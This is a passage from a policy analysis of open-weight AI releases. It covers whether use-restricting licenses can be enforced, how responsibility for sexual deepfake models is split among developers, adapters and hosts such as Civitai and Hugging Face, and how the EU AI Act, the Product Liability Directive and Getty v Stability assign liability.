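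Xu and colleagues compared these models with packages on PyPI, a public collection of Python software. Starting from packages under the GPL, they scored how restrictive later licenses were, from 0 to 1. The average fell from 1.00 to 0.42 in two steps and then roughly leveled off. Their explanation is that software packages list their dependencies in a machine-readable form, while weights carry no such record. This is plausible, but the comparison is loose, because the GPL's sharing requirements are not use restrictions and the two measures differ.

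The researchers also simulated how Hugging Face could handle models with no license information. Copying an ancestor's terms onto these models had no effect on the horizon until the platform treated at least half of them. Many have no ancestor with stated terms, so there is nothing to copy. Making developers declare a license worked better, and the average horizon reached 19.8 steps when 75% of the missing cases were resolved. However, the simulation assigned a restrictive license wherever there was nothing to inherit, which completes the record but could impose limits that no developer chose.

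### Would a court enforce the terms?

Enforcement is hard to find. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, reported that no model creator had gone to court to enforce such terms. The only action had been some account suspensions, which don't stop people from using weights they have downloaded. They considered Stable Diffusion a perfect test case because its terms would prohibit sexual images of real people made without their consent and many people had used it to make them, but no developer had sued. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue website owners over such images made with altered open models, but the case was brought under California's business code and did not depend on a license. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues still described use clauses as untested in court.

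Lawsuits are expensive, but Henderson and Lemley noted that some of these developers are among the largest companies in the world. They saw a bigger problem in copyright law, which protects creative expression, because weights may be purely functional numbers that it doesn't cover. The lawyer writing for Sonar had the same doubt, and expected anyone accused of violating a RAIL to argue first that they didn't need a license.

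If they are right, the infringement claim fails, leaving only a claim for breach of contract. A contract binds the people who made it, so someone who got the weights from a third party may have agreed to nothing. Some American courts also refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying that copyright law allows. To bind later users, RAILs require anyone who adapts the model to put the restrictions into a new agreement with the next user. The findings of Xu and colleagues suggest that the first person to adapt a model often fails to do this.

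Developers can strengthen the contract claim. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) advises rights holders who need compliance to add contractual terms or gated access (control over who may download the files). This gives the developer a clear agreement with the first recipient but does little about copies that spread beyond that recipient, as Meta found with LLaMA 1.

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI are unacceptable, since a statute applies even to people who never accepted a license. They also welcome the fact that some license terms are hard to enforce, such as Llama 2's ban on using the model's output to improve other large language models, which protects Meta from competitors more than it protects the public. Legislators have sometimes relied on licenses instead. California's AI Transparency Act makes providers require licensees to preserve a model's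 ability to mark its output as AI-generated, and providers must revoke the license within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed that ability. If the model's weights are open, a licensee whose license is revoked would lose permission to use the model but could still run it.

### Who obeys a license nobody enforces

Even a perfectly enforceable clause would not deter someone already prepared to commit a crime. Sonar's analysis predicted that BLOOM's ban on medical advice would have some effect, because hospitals and medical device makers employ people to check license terms, but that its ban on harassment would have none, because serial harassers don't read license agreements.

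The main defense of use clauses is that they can deter companies without anyone suing. Contractor and colleagues observed that companies have their lawyers review the licenses of the software they use, and expected companies to follow the restrictions voluntarily to avoid expensive litigation. This works only if a company believes that someone could sue. Doubts about copyright might lead some lawyers to disregard the restrictions, while others will avoid a risk that no court has settled. The argument is reasonable, but the paper gave no figures on how often a clause had stopped a company.

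Use clauses are therefore most likely to prevent careless or overambitious use by organizations with something to lose, such as a company tempted to sell that weather forecaster's predictions in Florida. They would do almost nothing to stop the attackers who matter in the case of GLM-5.3, so a developer should not count them as reducing the marginal risk from those attackers.

When a clause is too broad, conscientious users will also have to ask permission for harmless work or give it up. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion page that BigScience opened, a researcher objected to the rule that users must disclose machine-generated text. The rule affected the researcher's whole field, linguistic steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text. The RAIL Initiative tells people with harmless but forbidden uses to ask the licensor for an exception,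 but less conscientious users will carry on without one.

Supporters also hope that licenses will establish norms, and there is some sign of agreement on what the norms should be. When McDuff and colleagues compared seven licenses in 2024, almost all had clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Some of this agreement may only reflect copying, since several licenses share nearly identical wording. Developers have also undercut their own terms, because users have little reason to think a developer is serious about a prohibition when its model helps them break it. Henderson and Lemley found that models did not refuse requests for medical, financial or legal advice even where the provider's terms prohibited this.

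## Dividing responsibility after release

Some critics of open release expect that if someone ignores a license and nobody sues, no one will answer for the harm, because each party has an excuse that is at least partly true. A user can say that one image or scam message adds almost nothing to the total, or that they used the model in a way everyone permits. Whoever adapted the model can say they changed only one part of what somebody else built, and the host can say it only stored a file. The developer can say it trained the original but cannot see or stop what people do with their copies. A victim may therefore get no help from any of them, even if each gives a reasonable answer.

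*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes AI supply chains as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make it hard to trace a failure or find out who could fix it. *No One to Blame* (2026) sorts failures of accountability into nine conditions, including gaps between organizations in a supply chain, and argues that any one of these conditions makes accountability impossible.

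In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the name "the problem of many hands" to a difficulty in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the outcome. Thompson asked what each official did, knew and could have done, rather than blaming whoever is at the top or the whole group. We can ask the same about everyone who handles a model.

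### How engineers see their own part

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers readily admitted that AI systems could do harm, but almost always thought someone earlier or later in the supply chain should deal with it. One had built a translation demo from existing parts. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying open-source framework, and he left any bias in the translations for the eventual client to deal with. Another compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making machines and can't help it if a customer uses one to make gun barrels.

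Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that an engineer can work on one without knowing much about the rest. Modularity makes it possible to build large programs, but it also makes it seem normal to know nothing about the people a program affects.

Some of this distance was a choice, though. One participant's company offered its software both as an open-source release and as a download that required an email address, and he preferred the download because the company then knew who its customers were. Another company canceled a contract after the press reported that the customer was using the software unethically. Widder and Nafus recruited partly through their own contacts, so the interviews cannot show how common either attitude is.

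A companion study, *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022), draws on interviews with eleven members of an open-source project that makes software for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. The project's leaders publicly opposed pornographic deepfakes and banned people who asked for help making them. They believed they could do little else, because their license let anyone use the code for any purpose and anyone could remove a filter. They also feared that a filter would drive users to a copy run by people with no rules, and they pointed out that competing programs existed anyway.

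These are serious points, but the interviews also contain evidence against them. The developers could see some of the misuse. One leader sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports the software sent back, though he tried not to read those details because he wanted the reports for fixing bugs. Another participant thought a built-in restriction would stop a lot of people, because most of those who want such videos can't program. The leaders concluded that a filter was pointless because they could not stop everyone, but that conclusion doesn't follow.

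The project's leaders did respond to pressure. GitHub, which hosted the code, had put the project behind a login wall, and Google had removed it from search results. The leaders then published their statement on acceptable uses and adopted a code of conduct. GitHub had required the code of conduct before it would remove the wall.

### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are a good test of the many-hands argument because people have counted the models behind them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, that their makers had tagged "Celebrity". In practice, the tag means that a model produces pictures of a particular real person. People had downloaded these models 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. In a smaller set labeled by hand, the study found about 2,000 such models, 96% of them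 depicting women. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Most of the Civitai models were LoRAs, small add-on files that adjust a base model without changing its original weights. Someone with a good home computer can make one from as few as 20 photographs in as little as 15 minutes.

Nobody knows how many sexual images were made with these models. Hawkins and colleagues generated none, for ethical reasons, and people who run a model on their own computers leave no public record. About 15% of the models were tagged "sexy" and well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw", but Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so makers had a reason not to tag their models as sexual.

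The counts weaken the claim that too many people are involved to deal with. There may be millions of users, but only 2,804 accounts uploaded all 34,439 adapted models, and one account uploaded 975 of them. Most models in the hand-labeled set were on one host, with 1,884 on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face.

The developers of the base models, Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, could have removed more sexual material from their training data. Hawkins and colleagues doubt that this would achieve much, because people can easily train it back in with adapters. But the developers' decisions mattered. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released its Flux model, and by December 44% of the Flux LoRAs appearing on Civitai were for making pictures of real people. Although Black Forest Labs could not see people generating images, it could have counted these LoRAs on the public website,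 as the researchers did.

People who adapt a model have the weakest excuse. Someone who collects photographs of a woman, trains a model on them and names it after her knows whom it depicts and could have asked for her consent. Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent in any of the model descriptions they examined on Hugging Face. Users decide what a picture shows and whether to publish it. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish such intimate images without consent.

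Hosts could have searched for the tag or for famous names, asked for proof of consent, deleted models and banned the busiest uploaders. Hugging Face's rules already prohibited content published without the consent of the people it depicts, but the company seems mostly to have waited for complaints. Civitai's rules covered only the images on display, so a model made for sexual deepfakes could stay if its sample images were decent. Yet Civitai could evidently enforce a rule it took seriously. It had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child sexual abuse material, and the researchers found no models designed to produce photorealistic children. GitHub was also inconsistent. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), it quickly removed some models after users flagged them but left a well-known face-swapping project in place.

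Civitai lost its credit card processor in May 2025, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported. The same month it banned all models of real people, which 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes to pressure from payment companies and to new laws. The payment processor had no part in making or sharing the models, but it could threaten Civitai's income, which neither the victims nor the base models' developers had managed to do.

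Civitai later deleted at least 50,000 models. About 5,000 of them, roughly a tenth, then reappeared on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model" that hide what they do (404 Media, *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). The new names make the models harder for both moderators and customers to find. Civitai identifies each file by a hash, a code computed from its contents, so an exact copy has the same hash under any name. If hosts shared lists of hashes, they could block exact copies automatically, though altering a file slightly would get around this.

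### Harm that breaks no rule

Making a model of a real woman without her consent is a recognizable wrong. License clauses that restrict use and marginal-risk analysis both require a recognizable wrong, because a clause has to describe the act it forbids, and Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as an increase in risk from intentional misuse. But when harm builds up from uses that everyone permits, no one violates a clause and there may be no bad intent to analyze.

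*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) analyzed more than 40 million images and 230,000 models from Civitai and found a disproportionate rise in sexual content and in deepfakes, aimed particularly at women. The deepfakes are misuse, but a sexual picture of an invented adult generally breaks no rule. Users don't always intend the sexual content either, since research cited by Hawkins and colleagues found that image models sexualize women more often than men. No single picture of an imaginary woman harms anyone in particular, but Wagner and Cetinic worry that so many of them make degrading treatment of women seem normal.

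The evidence for the pattern is better than the evidence for the harm. A count of images on Civitai shows what people on that site like to make, and they may have come there because other services refused them. It does not show that anybody's attitudes changed. But if a release is acceptable until someone proves aggregate harm, and no one in the chain has a duty to look for it, the harm may never be proven. Z.ai and Concordia AI leave systemic risks out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes those risks worse.

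Somebody therefore has to be responsible for the aggregate harm. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, mentions Thompson's remedy of creating additional bodies with a duty of oversight and giving conflicting responsibilities to different organizations. This remedy is well suited to the problem of overseeing model hosts. A host has the best figures on what people upload and download, but it can also have a financial reason not to examine them closely. Civitai, for example, sold the currency that its users spend on generating images. An outside body with access to hosts' figures would not have that conflict. It could not identify a culprit for aggregate harm, because there may be none, but it could tell developers what their models had become popular for before they released the next version.

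### Matching duties to powers

The usual reply to the many-hands argument is that responsibility can be assigned according to each party's power to act. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing it by what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The organization that uses an AI system would remain primarily responsible, but developers and others would answer for the risks they had shaped. The paper acknowledges that the organization may know little about these risks, because suppliers keep information to themselves or don't realize that they have created a risk, and because some risks appear only when parts from different suppliers are combined.

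The deepfake case shows that responsibility can be divided this way. The person who adapted the model knew whom it depicted, the host could remove it, and the developer could see from public listings what its model had become popular for. Their duties overlap, but parties who could each have prevented a harm can all be at fault, so it is a poor excuse that another should have acted first. Responsibility is harder to assign when a risk arises from combining components, because nobody can be expected to test a product that does not exist yet. Whoever combines the components should have the duty to test the result, because they are the first who can.

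Parties also need to know their duties in advance, so developers have another reason to follow Kapoor and colleagues' advice and state which responsibilities they leave to others. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit of companies and civil-society groups, published the guidance by Srikumar and colleagues, which lists measures for each party in the chain. Parties with such a list can no longer excuse themselves by saying they didn't know what to do.

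A developer cannot hand over a duty just by writing it down. If the documentation tells "downstream developers" to add filters, a company building a product may well add them, but a person running the model at home can ignore the instruction. When judging the risk of a release, a developer should assume that home users will not perform any duties left to them.

### What releasers say they owe

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, is fairly specific about its own role. Before releasing its Inkling models in 2026, it tested them internally, gave four outside organizations early access, and fine-tuned versions to stop refusing harmful requests so it could see what they were capable of. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* acknowledges that refusals won't last as a safeguard once weights are public. The company promises to widen access in stages and fund defensive research. But it also writes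 that most of this work "happens outside our lab", and it does not say who should respond if someone adapts Inkling for harmful purposes.

Nvidia and its partners say less about their own duties. Their Open Secure AI Alliance, founded in July 2026, develops open tools for defenders. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* calls for strong safeguards, clear rules against misuse and rigorous evaluation, without saying who must provide them. It also correctly argues that the risk of misuse is not unique to open models, but a closed developer can still cut off a customer. It is a pity that the duties are left unassigned, because the founding partners could agree on who checks uploads, who receives complaints and who tells the developer. They include developers such as Mistral and Thinking Machines and hosts such as Hugging Face, GitHub and Fireworks AI.

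Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and dozens of others signed an industry letter in support of open weights the same month. Google and OpenAI joined within days, but Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) summarizes the letter as favoring a stronger open ecosystem over prohibition. The foundation, which also signed, concedes that released weights are "beyond any single developer's control" and that modified versions can be hard to trace. Even with a stronger ecosystem, the victim still has to find a person or company that will answer a complaint. Meta's Llama license puts the duty to avoid harmful uses on those who accept it.

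Z.ai and Concordia AI go furthest in assigning duties to others. Tse and colleagues write that adapters, hosts and application builders each need their own internal safety processes, because the developer's processes are not passed on with the weights. They see hosts as the natural place to check customers' identities and monitor use. They also admit, more candidly than the other statements, that it is an open question who bears responsibility when someone modifies a model for harmful purposes. But GLM-5.3's license includes none of these duties, so adapters and hosts of that model have them only if they accept them or a law imposes them.

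### How the law divides it

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", normally the company that first puts the model on the market. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Tse and colleagues explain that someone who adapts a model becomes a provider once the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest a numerical test: whether the adaptation used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties then cover only its own changes.

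This test is easy to apply, but it measures effort rather than danger. A company that retrains a large model extensively may pass the threshold. Someone who spends 15 minutes making a deepfake LoRA or strips the safeguards from GLM-5.3 will fall far below it. These people do not take on a provider's duties, though other rules may still apply to them.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who shares a model is not liable under it. A company that builds such a model into a product it sells is liable for defects in the product, including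 those that come from the model. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it on the market counts as the manufacturer of the modified version.

Companies that release weights for free but sell access to the same model are in a less certain position, because a court could consider the free release part of their business. License clauses that restrict use might also weaken their position, since the directive describes free and open-source software as software that people can freely use and modify. Deepfake victims will probably gain little from the directive either way. It covers medically recognized psychological harm, but it is hard to call a model defective when it does exactly what its adapter built it to do.

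The English High Court considered a developer's responsibility for outputs in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided in November 2025. Getty, a photo agency, had dropped its main copyright claims during the trial. The judge rejected the remaining copyright claim because the weights of Stable Diffusion did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs and so were not an infringing copy. Getty won a small part of its trademark claim because early versions of the model had sometimes produced images with imitation Getty or iStock watermarks. It was later allowed to appeal the ruling on the weights.

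Stability argued that users were responsible for the watermarked images because they had written the prompts. The judge disagreed because Stability controlled the training that had taught the model to draw watermarks. But a university group and another company had published the first versions for download, and Stability was liable for those versions only where people had used them through its own services. The decision holds a developer responsible for a fault that came from its own training, even when someone else wrote the prompt. It is much weaker support for holding a developer responsible when someone has deliberately retrained its model to do harm, because the users in this case had not been trying to produce a watermark.
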